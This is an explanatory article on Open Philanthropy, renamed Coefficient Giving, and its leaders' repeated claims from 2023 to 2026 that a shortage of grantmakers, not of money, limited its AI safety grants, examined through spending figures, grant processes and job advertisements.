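# Grantmaker Capacity as the Stated Limit on AI Safety Philanthropy Since 2022

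## The funder, its money and its AI teams at the end of 2022

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, through technical research, laws, standards and company practice. Its largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Since 2023 its leaders have said repeatedly that a shortage of grantmakers, not a shortage of money, held back their AI grants. Grantmakers are the staff who find, investigate and recommend grants, usually as program associates or program officers. Grantmaker capacity is the working time of qualified grantmakers and of the managers and operations staff they depend on.

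Open Philanthropy began with two donors, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna recalled that most people had advised the couple to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. Instead of hiring a foundation staff, they joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in a separate project whose research other donors could also use. The project launched as GiveWell Labs in late 2011, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*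 (Berger 2023) reports that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, across causes that ranged from malaria and farm animal welfare to AI. Alexander Berger was one of its two chief executives that year.

Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025 and said the purpose was to help more funders than its founding pair. Its programs became funds that other donors can join. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that the organization had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Good Ventures was still its largest funding partner in March 2026 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

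### Who decides on a grant

Open Philanthropy recommended grants but did not control the money. Good Ventures had no employees, and the *Governance* statement from shortly before Open Philanthropy changed its name explained that the foundation relied on the research and recommendations of Open Philanthropy's staff. Tuna and Moskovitz provided most of the grant money and also covered the operating costs. Grants came most commonly from Good Ventures, but also from donor-advised funds (charity accounts from which a donor recommends gifts) and two Open Philanthropy affiliates. Tuna chaired the board of the company that employed the grantmakers, and Moskovitz was also a member.

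A grant began with an investigator, often the program officer for the field, who worked out a proposal with the grantee and wrote the case for it. Senior leadership and the investigator then decided whether to recommend the grant, a step that Open Philanthropy called conditional approval. After legal checks, the outside funder decided whether to give formal approval. The funders made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, and most of the others fell through at the grantee's own request. That figure does not count proposals that staff may have dropped earlier because they expected the donors to object.

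Tuna was more directly involved in the early years, when the whole approval process was an email to her. In 2016 Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, both had to agree to every Open Philanthropy grant. An update of March 2017 described a looser arrangement, the "50/40/10 rule". Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could be grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, after basic checks for risk to the organisation. Helen Toner first set out this process in *Our Grantmaking So Far*; in the current version of her post, senior program staff or members of the leadership team give the sign-off. From the start, the plan was for leaders to check less as they came to trust each investigator.

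After 2023 the donors' involvement grew again. Karnofsky had gone on leave in March of that year to work directly on AI safety, and Berger became sole chief executive in July. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) reported that he was working more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than before. Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved, and the couple would now have input into some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. Berger expected them to keep giving great weight to the staff's advice. Tuna's account in the 2026 interview supports this in the case of AI. She had long cared most about global health, and she came to see AI as urgent only as she watched the technology advance and listened to the colleagues closest to it. The amount available for AI therefore depends in part on what Tuna and Moskovitz believe, even though they seldom judge individual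 grants.

### The teams that fund AI work

Three teams made AI grants. They and a biosecurity team belonged to a division called Longtermism, named for the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. In 2023 the division became Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) because, Berger explained, the leaders thought that AI and biological threats could endanger many people in the near future too.

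Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems safe and measuring their dangers. The team that funds it has the same name. In 2023, the team's list of subjects included interpretability (the study of the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour) and adversarial attacks, which expose rare failures. Redwood Research, which works on aligning AI systems (making them reliably do what their designers want), received a grant in 2022.

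AI governance and policy covers laws, standards, company practice and international agreements on AI. The team funded research into good policies and efforts to get companies and governments to adopt them. One of its grantees is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Open Philanthropy gave the center an early planning grant, with Luke Muehlhauser as investigator, to explore possible AI governance projects.

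Capacity building means funding training, careers and organisations that bring people into work on catastrophic risks. In its 2023 hiring announcement, Open Philanthropy said that one of the most important constraints on that work was the small number of people with the right motivation, context and skills. The capacity building team's grants ranged from support for 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, to hundreds of small awards to people changing careers. Much of this money went to AI safety, at times including the training of technical researchers, but some went to biosecurity or to effective altruism in general. Counts of AI grantmakers or AI spending therefore depend on how much capacity building they include.

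Proposals reached these teams by different routes, which place different demands on staff. In opportunistic grantmaking, staff judge proposals that come from outside, either by word of mouth or in response to a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on stated subjects. In active grantmaking, staff identify a missing project, find a founder for it and help start it. In regranting, a funder gives outside people or organizations a budget from which they make grants themselves. Open Philanthropy had tried all three in some form by the end of 2022, but its Regranting Challenge that year supported work on problems such as malnutrition and climate change and did not cover AI.

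### Staff from 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy had funded technical AI safety since 2015, under several leaders in turn. Daniel Dewey ran the program first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by around 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was managing Dewey and Olsson, and Asya Bergal spent half her time on the team.

Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left for other roles in 2021, and for a while nobody was in charge of the program. Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive, handled the larger grants, including Redwood Research's. Bergal handled the smaller ones, including a request for proposals that Beckstead had started and a fellowship for doctoral students. Karnofsky later switched to direct work, and Bergal moved to capacity building full-time.

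Ajeya Cotra took up technical grantmaking in October or November 2022; her own accounts differ on the month. Almost immediately, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had financed many of the same groups, collapsed. Emergency grants to groups that had lost this funding took all her time until about late January 2023. At the end of 2022, she was the only member of the technical team and had not yet begun ordinary grantmaking.

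The other two teams had more continuity. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) described himself as the leader of the governance work, and he still led it in the autumn of 2023, when the division opened a large public hiring round. Claire Zabel led capacity building at that time. By Berger's count, the division's program staff doubled between 2019 and 2022. Open Philanthropy made 38 hires in about a year and nearly doubled in size during 2022. The technical team shrank while the organisation grew, so a lack of money for salaries is unlikely to explain its size. It is more likely that its leaders left and the organisation was slow to replace them.

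### What a staff limit would mean

In May 2023, Berger named a different limit for the years up to 2022. He wrote that longtermist spending had historically depended mostly on the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking. That explanation is hard to separate from a shortage of staff, because grantmakers also find opportunities and, in active grantmaking, create them. A team with no spare time will see few projects worth funding, even if many exist.

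A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a year's grants equal the smallest of three sums:

- the money that the donors are willing to release;
- the cost of all the projects that clear the cost-effectiveness bar, which is the least expected good per dollar that a grant must promise to be recommended;
- the amount that the staff have time to investigate and approve.

When the third sum is the smallest, more money from the donors does not raise the total, but another grantmaker does once trained. When either of the other two is the smallest, a new grantmaker may help choose better grants but will not add much to their volume.

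The third sum is the number of staff hours multiplied by the dollars staff can grant per hour. A funder can raise the second figure by making larger grants, renewing old ones with less study, or trusting its investigators more. Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that deeper investigation uses more of its scarce staff capacity. Whether a funder is short of staff therefore depends partly on how much scrutiny it thinks a grant needs, and another funder with the same staff and a lower standard might have no shortage.

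In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team leader at Coefficient Giving stated the claim in a testable form. If the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, the leader wrote, the money that person would have moved would usually "sit in an account for another year". A commenter found this puzzling. He could name five organisations that could put more money to good use, and he had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder whose recruits investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars.

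The team leader replied that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it does not depend on one. Its next project may be worthwhile but still fall below the bar for funding. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, and the team does not have time to reassess them every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue for renewal. Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of staff time, so an unfunded need at a respected organisation is weak evidence for either side unless the reason is known. The reply also said that most of the team's new staff time would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more hours per grant than answering applications. If so, new hires could be valuable but add less to spending than the existing staff's average would suggest.

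The capacity explanation holds for a given year only if donors were ready to release more money, projects above the bar went uninvestigated or lacked a founder, and added staff led to more grants after a reasonable delay. It fails for that year if the leaders held back grants to save money, or if grantmakers with spare time could find little that cleared the bar. It also looks weak if spending rose steeply while staff numbers stayed the same, or if spending stayed flat after many hires, although changes in grant size could explain part of either pattern.

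If hiring and spending rose together, that would not settle whether staff time had limited spending, because a change in AI timelines, the estimates of when AI able to transform society will be built, may have caused both. Leaders who come to expect such AI sooner have reason to hire and spend more at the same time. Looking at when each rose helps to tell these explanations apart, and so does the choice of spending measure. The usual measure is commitments, the money promised to grantees in a year, which the funder may pay out over several years. A single large commitment can raise one year's total with little extra staff work, while payments may keep rising long after the decisions behind them.

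## What the funder's leaders said was holding back AI grants, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and September 2026, staff and leaders of Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) said at least a dozen times that a shortage of staff limited its AI grants. They argued that the funder had missed good grants it had the money to make, and that more staff would have let it make them.

### Understaffed teams in the autumn of 2023

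The earliest of these statements came in 2023, when many people in AI safety were saying that funding had become very tight. Shortly before the autumn hiring round, Ajeya Cotra, then Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical research, replied on the EA Forum that AI safety was a top priority for the funder and that it aimed to spend more. She wrote that all three teams whose work touched on AI were "quite understaffed" and could not evaluate every plausible AI grant. She had not opened a public call for technical proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

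Cotra was also cautious about new research organisations because, in her team's experience, seed money for young founders often led to complications that academic grants did not. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for such seed grants. The staff shortage made them harder to assess, because senior people had not had time to settle a general policy and each proposal had to be considered from scratch.

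When Open Philanthropy (2023) opened its joint hiring round on 29 September, it explained that its global catastrophic risks teams "feel pinched and really need more capacity". It had turned down "potentially promising opportunities" because staff had no time to investigate them. Its program officers expected larger teams to make significantly more grants at or above the existing bar. It also said that the capital available for work on catastrophic risks had fallen the year before, at least for the near term, just as the boom in interest in AI risk was producing more projects to consider.

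Open Philanthropy expected hiring to improve its grant decisions as well as increase the number of grants. It thought it was probably allocating tens of millions of dollars badly, in ways that more staff hours could reveal and correct. It gave the example of a $200,000 proposal that at first looks about as good as the funder's last dollar of spending. If an investigator correctly finds that the project is worth almost nothing and the funder declines it, the funder gains as much as if it had received another $200,000, even though its spending goes down.

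About two weeks later, Cotra went further in a post advertising jobs on her team, writing that all the GCR teams were "heavily capacity constrained", especially those working on AI, and hers probably more than the others. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought that amount "could pretty readily double or more" with more capacity for evaluation, research and operations.

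Cotra compared her team with an ideal one, which would know the most promising 5% to 30% of current and potential grantees well and hear about most plausible newcomers. It would also have time to consider a large share of them properly and to check what its big grants had achieved. Her team fell far short of this and had not even had time to get to know the academics who might work on safety. Her estimate that giving could double was therefore an expert's judgement based on a partial view of the field, not on a count of waiting proposals.

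Cotra's post also contained evidence against a simple link between staff and spending. Technical grants in 2022 and 2023 were considerably larger than in the several years before, although fewer full-time staff worked on them than in 2015 to 2021. The team also hadn't settled on what it wanted to fund. Cotra listed open questions, such as how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising, and said that better answers could change which research areas received the most money. New staff could help answer them, but that work would take time to produce any grants.

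### Berger's first admission and the 2024 staff reply

On 27 March 2024, in his review of the previous year, Berger conceded that "we've hired too slowly" for the GCR side of the organisation, whose grants had grown much faster than its program staff since 2019. As a result, he wrote, "we weren't staffed to take advantage of all of the opportunities" that had emerged as concern about AI spread. He partly blamed his own under-investment in recruitment. Because of it, Open Philanthropy had nearly missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, who by the time of the review was managing all its GCR work. Berger had learned of that chance only through a tip from Luke Muehlhauser. He hoped that the year's hires would let the teams catch up, but worried that too many of them would be junior. He added that other funders had long neglected these risks, which left few experienced professionals to recruit.

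Berger said Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks (GCR) over the next few years, but only if it could find enough projects above a bar that it had raised after the collapse of FTX. He estimated that the pool of such projects had been growing by around 50% a year, with early signs of a slowdown. If the growth stopped, the funder would have to choose between lowering the bar and moving money to other causes, and it had not decided which. He was thus already preparing for a time when a shortage of projects, rather than staff, would limit grants. He also said Open Philanthropy had paused new GCR commitments until early 2023, so a lack of staff cannot explain every grant it missed in the months before.

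One EA Forum reader thought the plan to double spending was far too conservative. The reader guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion it could presumably spend in total, while many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years. A staff member replied that "at least for now, the main reason is lack of staff capacity", and said that Open Philanthropy was working hard to hire but still wasn't finding as many qualified candidates for its AI roles as it wanted.

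The reply was the most direct statement yet that staff limited the total spent on AI. However, it gave no figures, and the phrase "at least for now" allowed for other limits later. Another commenter observed that the funder could, at least in theory, grant more money per hour of staff time.

### Few ready grants, and a second admission

After a critic complained of surprisingly little support for technical work, Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" for the past year or two, partly because the organisation had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But he said that when staff tried to learn what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. His comment probably dates from late 2024, since he was still setting up a new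 team and expected to publish an open call for applications within a few months, and the call was open by early March 2025.

Favaloro's qualification matters because nobody else described looking for the missed grants. It is evidence against the idea that many excellent proposals were waiting to be read. It is weaker evidence against the idea that more grantmakers would have produced more good grants, because "shovel-ready" excludes projects that still need a founder, a better plan or an invitation to apply. The search may also have missed some shovel-ready projects, given how little of the field the team covered. Berger later reported that the open call helped to more than triple technical giving in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. By then there was evidently fundable work that an open call could bring in, although better AI models had also made more kinds of safety research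 possible since Favaloro's search.

The second admission came on 6 March 2025, when *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and called this rate of spending "too slow". Berger thought the organisation should have expanded its support earlier and was now playing catch-up. He said the work had not been a higher priority because of "a mix of difficulty making qualified senior hires and disappointment with the returns" to past technical grants. A search for a senior outsider with technical experience had failed, and Favaloro took over the portfolio from Cotra late in 2024. On the disappointing returns, Berger thought the organisation had been slow to see how AI progress was changing what technical research could achieve.

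A fully staffed team that was equally disappointed with the results of technical research might also have spent little on it. Disappointment and understaffing may also have reinforced each other, since leaders who doubt a programme have less reason to push hard to hire for it. Berger did not say how much each contributed. He attributed low spending on technical research only partly to capacity, whereas the staff reply of 2024 had called capacity the main reason for low AI spending as a whole.

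He made a smaller admission about information security, which includes protecting AI model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. He said Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early but had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff, so no one had been clearly responsible for the work in recent years.

In the letter, Berger also said that a central question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. One major consideration was whether his staff could find projects that could use the available money quickly and cost-effectively.

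### The same complaint while spending rose

The funder's staff kept describing a shortage of grantmakers after AI grants began to grow quickly. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a job advertisement from November 2025, Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical team, wrote that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025 (Mendel, 2025). With only three grant investigators, it was still "often bottlenecked by our grantmaker bandwidth". He said that if a strong candidate turned down an offer, the team would most likely make one fewer hire, and tens of millions of dollars would not reach valuable projects.

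Mendel also raised the objection that a team so short of staff could accept weaker candidates. He said the team would lower its hiring bar slightly, but that lowering it a lot would do diffuse damage in the long run. He acknowledged that the team might have this trade-off wrong. The number of grantmakers it could hire therefore depended partly on the standard it had chosen.

A critic who had spoken with Coefficient Giving three times replied to Mendel that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise promising work on the hardest parts of alignment. The critic thought one person with that understanding might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Mendel had made a similar point, saying that when the team neglected an area, it was often because they lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Where expertise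 was lacking, more hours from the existing staff might not help much.

Around the same time, Muehlhauser (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, wrote that scaling up active grantmaking would require "a lot more staff". He was advertising for a recruiter to help the program teams find founders, so the shortage extended beyond grantmakers to the people who support them. He expected the limit on hiring to be a lack of qualified applicants.

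In his letter of 12 March 2026, Berger wrote that larger grants to existing groups and the creation of new ones both competed for "scarce grantmaker time". He was willing to accept that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year if the teams chose the slower work of creating organisations, for the sake of later growth. Good Ventures, meanwhile, was "eager to accelerate their giving".

Two other remarks in the letter describe a shortage of funding, but neither shows that Good Ventures was refusing to pay for AI grants. Berger wrote that funding "still falls well short of the opportunity set across our focus areas", which cover everything the organisation supports, from malaria to farm animals. He also wrote that by early 2025 the main bottlenecks to technical AI safety progress were funding and talent, but there he was describing what researchers lacked.

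Julian Hazell gave the most direct account of missed grants in spring 2026, when he had just left the governance team after two and a half years. He wrote that he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly above the bar wait too long or get rejected, mainly because there were too few grantmakers. He said the field was far from being limited by money or ideas. He also argued that donors give more readily when someone skilled can find and check projects for them. If so, hiring grantmakers can increase the amount of money available as well as how quickly it is spent.

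When a reader asked Hazell *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, he replied that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting bright young applicants but had a much greater shortage of people with perhaps six or more years of experience who could manage others and set strategy. Muehlhauser did not fully agree. He said that general grantmaking jobs often suited recent graduates, but that the organisation could hire only so many of them before it needed more managers.

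In May 2026 Muehlhauser extended the argument beyond Coefficient Giving in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of it was bottlenecked by "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". Coefficient Giving alone expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures in AI grants that year, and each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. In a footnote, he named founders as another bottleneck, though he thought grantmakers could find more of them by searching longer. On 17 May the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the post in a comment, naming five organisations that could use more money.

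In an interview published on 3 September, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year. He did not mention a shortage of grantmakers, but this omission means little because Smith edited the interview for length and none of the published questions concerned hiring.

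Days later, between 8 and 10 September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) repeated the claim. The writer had led the AI and biosecurity grants for 18 months, which fits Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president. She wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". By then the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. Her claim was about impact, which she said she would put ahead of moving money where the two conflicted. She also expected to keep declining many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important bets, and more staff would not necessarily change those decisions.

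### Which speakers made the whole case

In the table, "implied" means that the speaker's argument depends on the claim although the speaker did not make it outright.

| Speaker and date | Missed good grants | Money available | More staff would help | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, September 2023 | Stated | Implied | Stated | Available capital had fallen |
| Cotra, October 2023 | Implied | Implied | Stated | Strategy still unsettled |
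| Berger, March 2024 | Stated | Stated, with conditions | Stated | Supply of projects might slow |
| Staff reply, 2024 | Implied | Implied | Stated | "At least for now" |
| Favaloro, late 2024 | In doubt | Not mentioned | Implied | Few excellent grants were ready |
| Berger, March 2025 | Implied | Implied | In part | Disappointment with past grants |
| Mendel, November 2025 | Stated | Implied | Stated | The team chose a high hiring bar |
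| Muehlhauser, late 2025 | Implied | Not mentioned | Stated | Qualified applicants were scarce |
| Berger, March 2026 | Implied | Stated | Implied | AI giving might not rise much |
| Hazell, spring 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Senior people were the scarcest |
| Muehlhauser, May 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Founders were scarce too |
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Implied | Implied | Stated | Would still decline good proposals |

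Only Berger in March 2024, Hazell and Muehlhauser in May 2026 made all three claims outright, and Berger's promise of money was conditional. The speakers most often left unstated the claim that money was available. Outside reporting supports that claim for the later years. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, written in late 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they could, and about $10 billion was already in Good Ventures. That wealth does not show how much they would have approved for AI in a given year. The claim is weaker still for 2023, when Open Philanthropy itself reported a fall in capital.

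None of the speakers estimated the dollar value of the proposals the teams turned down or left unread for lack of time. Their statements are good evidence that the teams had too much to do, but weak evidence of how much more they would have given with a larger staff.

### Job advertisements as evidence

Open Philanthropy's announcement, Cotra's October post, Mendel's post and both of Muehlhauser's were job advertisements, and the 2024 staff reply ended by asking readers to encourage people to apply. A recruiter has reason to make each hire sound decisive, so the claims about what one recruit would achieve are the least reliable. Muehlhauser's figure of more than $30 million fits the technical team's record in 2025, when three investigators handled over $140 million, or about $47 million each, but the next person may add less than that average.

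The advertisers also knew the facts better than anyone outside, because they handled the proposals themselves. They told candidates things that would not help recruitment. Open Philanthropy said that its capital had shrunk, and Cotra said that much of her strategy was still undecided. Hiring takes time from the people who run it, so grantmakers who were already short of time were unlikely to run repeated rounds unless they believed that more colleagues would help.

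Berger had less to gain from his two admissions, both of which appeared in annual reviews. He invited general applications, but neither review listed a current opening for an AI grantmaker. The 2024 openings were in people operations and finance, and the 2025 openings were for operations staff, a head of people and a chief of staff for biosecurity. He was also criticising an organisation that he ran. Hazell had left Coefficient Giving by the time he described the delayed proposals, but he still wanted to draw people into grantmaking and was about to join another funder.

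Some speakers wanted instead to answer critics. Cotra's first comment, the 2024 staff reply and Favaloro's comment all responded to people who thought that AI safety was short of money or that Open Philanthropy was giving too little. It is easier to tell such critics that you are short of staff than that you have a low opinion of the field's results. The staff reply mentioned only capacity. Berger disclosed the disappointment with past technical grants in March 2025, after Open Philanthropy had begun to expand them.

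## How staff time limits grants

People who said a staff shortage limited AI safety grants rarely gave a breakdown of staff hours. A single grant takes several people's time over months or years, and some of that work is about the same for large and small grants.

### One grant from first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a typical grant into five stages. The first, "strong interest", begins when an investigator finds a person or organisation that might merit support and talks to them about their work. Staff find most grantees this way, without an open call. If the idea still looks good, the investigator writes a short note to a manager or other senior colleague, listing the questions to settle. The note keeps staff from spending weeks on a grant their seniors would turn down. Some teams routinely use this step, while others use it only for large or complex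 grants.

Finding grantees can take more time than judging their proposals. Mendel spent most of his time trying to attract better proposals, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), another version of his November job advertisement. He drafted public calls, suggested research projects to promising people and steered applicants towards more ambitious plans.

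During an investigation, the grantmaker asks what the grantee wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how the plan would change with more or less money. This usually takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants. Open Philanthropy said earlier that a small or urgent grant, or one to a familiar group, could take a week or less. These are calendar times, not hours of staff work, and an investigator can have several grants open at once. Open Philanthropy estimated that the grantee would spend 2 to 10 hours on the process, and Coefficient Giving now estimates around 20. Either investigations have become more thorough or the earlier estimate was too low.

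Some large grants need two investigators. Mendel often worked with a generalist, who looked into matters such as the health of an organisation's board while he judged the research.

For conditional approval, the investigator writes a fuller case for a manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within one or two weeks. Writing the case can take longer than that. Hazell, the former governance grantmaker, pointed out that a grant that looks obvious to someone who has spent months in a field may not look obvious to a chief executive with many other duties. Part of a grantmaker's job is therefore to explain and argue for good grants inside the organisation. Another member of the governance team wrote in autumn 2025 that approvers were very short of time, which pushed junior staff to spend longer on each investigation so that approvers would not need to ask for more. By May 2026 the same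 person thought this was out of date.

Approvers' time is a separate limit on grants. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a job advertisement from November 2025, called leadership capacity "an increasingly important constraint" as grants grew. It offered up to four posts, three of them for chiefs of staff who would take work off team leaders. If approvers are the scarcest staff, hiring another investigator may only add to the write-ups awaiting approval.

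Formal approval involves the grants team, which handles legal and payment work for every cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grants Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, an associate decides how to structure each grant, carries out due diligence on the recipient, keeps records, answers questions and tracks payments. The team had eleven members and processed more than 1,000 grants a year, or over 90 per member. Open Philanthropy counted more than 800 grants in 2022. The median time to payment in 2024 ranged from 22 days for American charities and for individuals to 76 days for foreign universities.

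After payment, the investigator usually checks in about every six months. Open Philanthropy had once expected to review each grant in depth, but it learned little from closely tracking risky grants, because few clearly succeeded or failed, and it settled for informal calls (Davis 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). For a renewal, the investigator could skip the "strong interest" step, return to the questions left open the first time and score the predictions made then. Even so, a team that makes more grants this year will have more calls and renewals to handle next year.

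Due diligence, record-keeping, payment and check-ins need not take longer for a $10 million grant than for a $100,000 grant to a similar organisation. Investigation and approval often take longer for large grants, but not a hundred times longer. Small grants therefore tend to use more staff time per dollar. The type of recipient can affect staff time more than the sum does. Jay K, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals, grants overseas and grants with special restrictions carry further hidden costs.

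Grantmakers also do work that isn't tied to a particular grant. Hazell guessed that this took a third of his time at Coefficient Giving. It included advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and managing colleagues, and introducing people who might work together.

### Three ways to double spending

A simple identity connects this work to a team's yearly total:

**yearly spending = number of grantmakers × grants each completes in a year × average grant size**

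A hypothetical team of four grantmakers who each complete ten grants a year, averaging $1 million per grant, gives $40 million a year. The team could double that total by doubling the number of grantmakers, the number of grants each completes, or the average grant size.

| Invented team | Grantmakers | Grants each per year | Average size | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 10 | $1 million | $40 million |
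| Twice the staff | 8 | 10 | $1 million | $80 million |
| Twice the grants per person | 4 | 20 | $1 million | $80 million |
| Twice the grant size | 4 | 10 | $2 million | $80 million |

In practice the terms affect one another. Eight investigators may overload the same approvers and grants associates, so each investigator completes fewer grants. Larger grants may need longer study. If each person must complete twenty grants, each grant gets about half the attention, unless the team chooses easier ones or vets more lightly.

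The number of grants completed also leaves out the time a team spends on proposals it declines. Someone who funds ten of a hundred applications has still read the other ninety. An open call that draws many weak applications can therefore lower the number of grants each person completes, even if everyone works just as hard.

The identity holds by definition, whatever the real limit on spending is, so it cannot show whether leaders are right when they say they need more grantmakers. They are claiming that hiring is the best way to raise the total, and that raising the other two terms would reduce quality too much.

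### How well a team covers its field

Understaffed teams also miss people who never apply. The ideal team that Cotra described in October 2023 would have strong relationships across the field, good ways of hearing about newcomers (such as application forms), and enough time to consider them, and it would review past grants well. It would also have relationships with important people who don't need grants, such as safety researchers at AI companies.

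Relationships and application forms determine which projects a team knows about. If staff don't have time to consider newcomers, the team passes them over without judging their merits. Reviewing past grants improves later decisions but may not lead to any new grants that year, so a busy team can easily put it off.

Cotra's own team fell far short. It had no application forms and had not got to know academics who could work on safety. It had only two people, including Max Nadeau, who had joined the week before, while capacity building had eight and governance and biosecurity had five each. Cotra guessed that the capacity building and biosecurity teams covered their fields considerably better than she covered hers. Her team had fewer staff and possibly more people to get to know, because many technical researchers had recently become interested in safety.

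Poor coverage makes a staff shortage hard to measure. A professor who would have taken up safety research with the right encouragement, but never heard from the funder, does not appear among the rejected proposals, and the grantmakers cannot count such people. Cotra's four measures would have allowed a rough check, for example by listing the leading academics in a subfield and counting how many the team had spoken to, but she gave no such figures.

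New staff can widen coverage if they know subjects that their colleagues do not. A colleague commenting on Mendel's advertisement wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had drawn in better proposals by helping to write those parts of the public call. He could also evaluate them faster and was more comfortable defending them to others. The colleague was supporting a recruitment drive, but the example illustrates how a specialist can add more good grants than a generalist working the same hours.

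### Renewals, open calls and active grantmaking

An hour of staff work moves very different sums depending on where a grant comes from. Renewals often take the least staff time because the investigator already knows the organisation and can often skip a stage. The investigator may also be able to recommend a large sum. Muehlhauser wrote that his team especially wanted to scale up its best performers.

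Some renewals still take much more staff time than simple approval would. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker posting as "cb" wrote in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that staff can help grantees plan, expand and make important hires. One colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security and on new programmes to address them.

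Requests for proposals bring in unfamiliar applicants, whom staff must sort before they can investigate. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* describes how its AI governance team did this. An applicant first spent up to an hour on a short expression of interest. Those who passed spent two to six hours on a full proposal, and a grantmaker began an investigation only after a second review. Staff planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest so that they could concentrate on the promising ones. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. The team preferred to leave projects under $200,000 a year to other funders, which suits a funder whose grants all take some staff time regardless of size.

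Active grantmaking adds work before there is any proposal to read, and the search for a founder may fail and produce no grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that this approach needs "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than proposals or renewals, though he gave no hours for any of them. Counting only a new organisation's first year may overstate the staff time needed per dollar, because an organisation that does well can later receive large renewals for much less work.

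A single grant can be both opportunistic and active. Around the end of 2024, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations, gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try an ambitious project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded a company called Theorem and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The grant became a hundred times larger and changed purpose because Mendel spent extra hours on it.

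By 2026 the AI teams wanted to do much more active grantmaking. Muehlhauser said this was because their AI timelines had become shorter and many important gaps had attracted no good applications. He wanted, for example, a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for verifying that parties keep to agreements on AI. Berger also made "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" a goal for the whole organisation that year.

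The governance team closed its request for proposals on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it was moving staff time from the call to finding and filling critical gaps, and would probably open more governance calls later. It had earlier warned in the call that it might pause it if staff could not keep up with applications. Muehlhauser wrote in May that the team had to close the call to make the shift, but would rather have had enough staff to keep it open as well.

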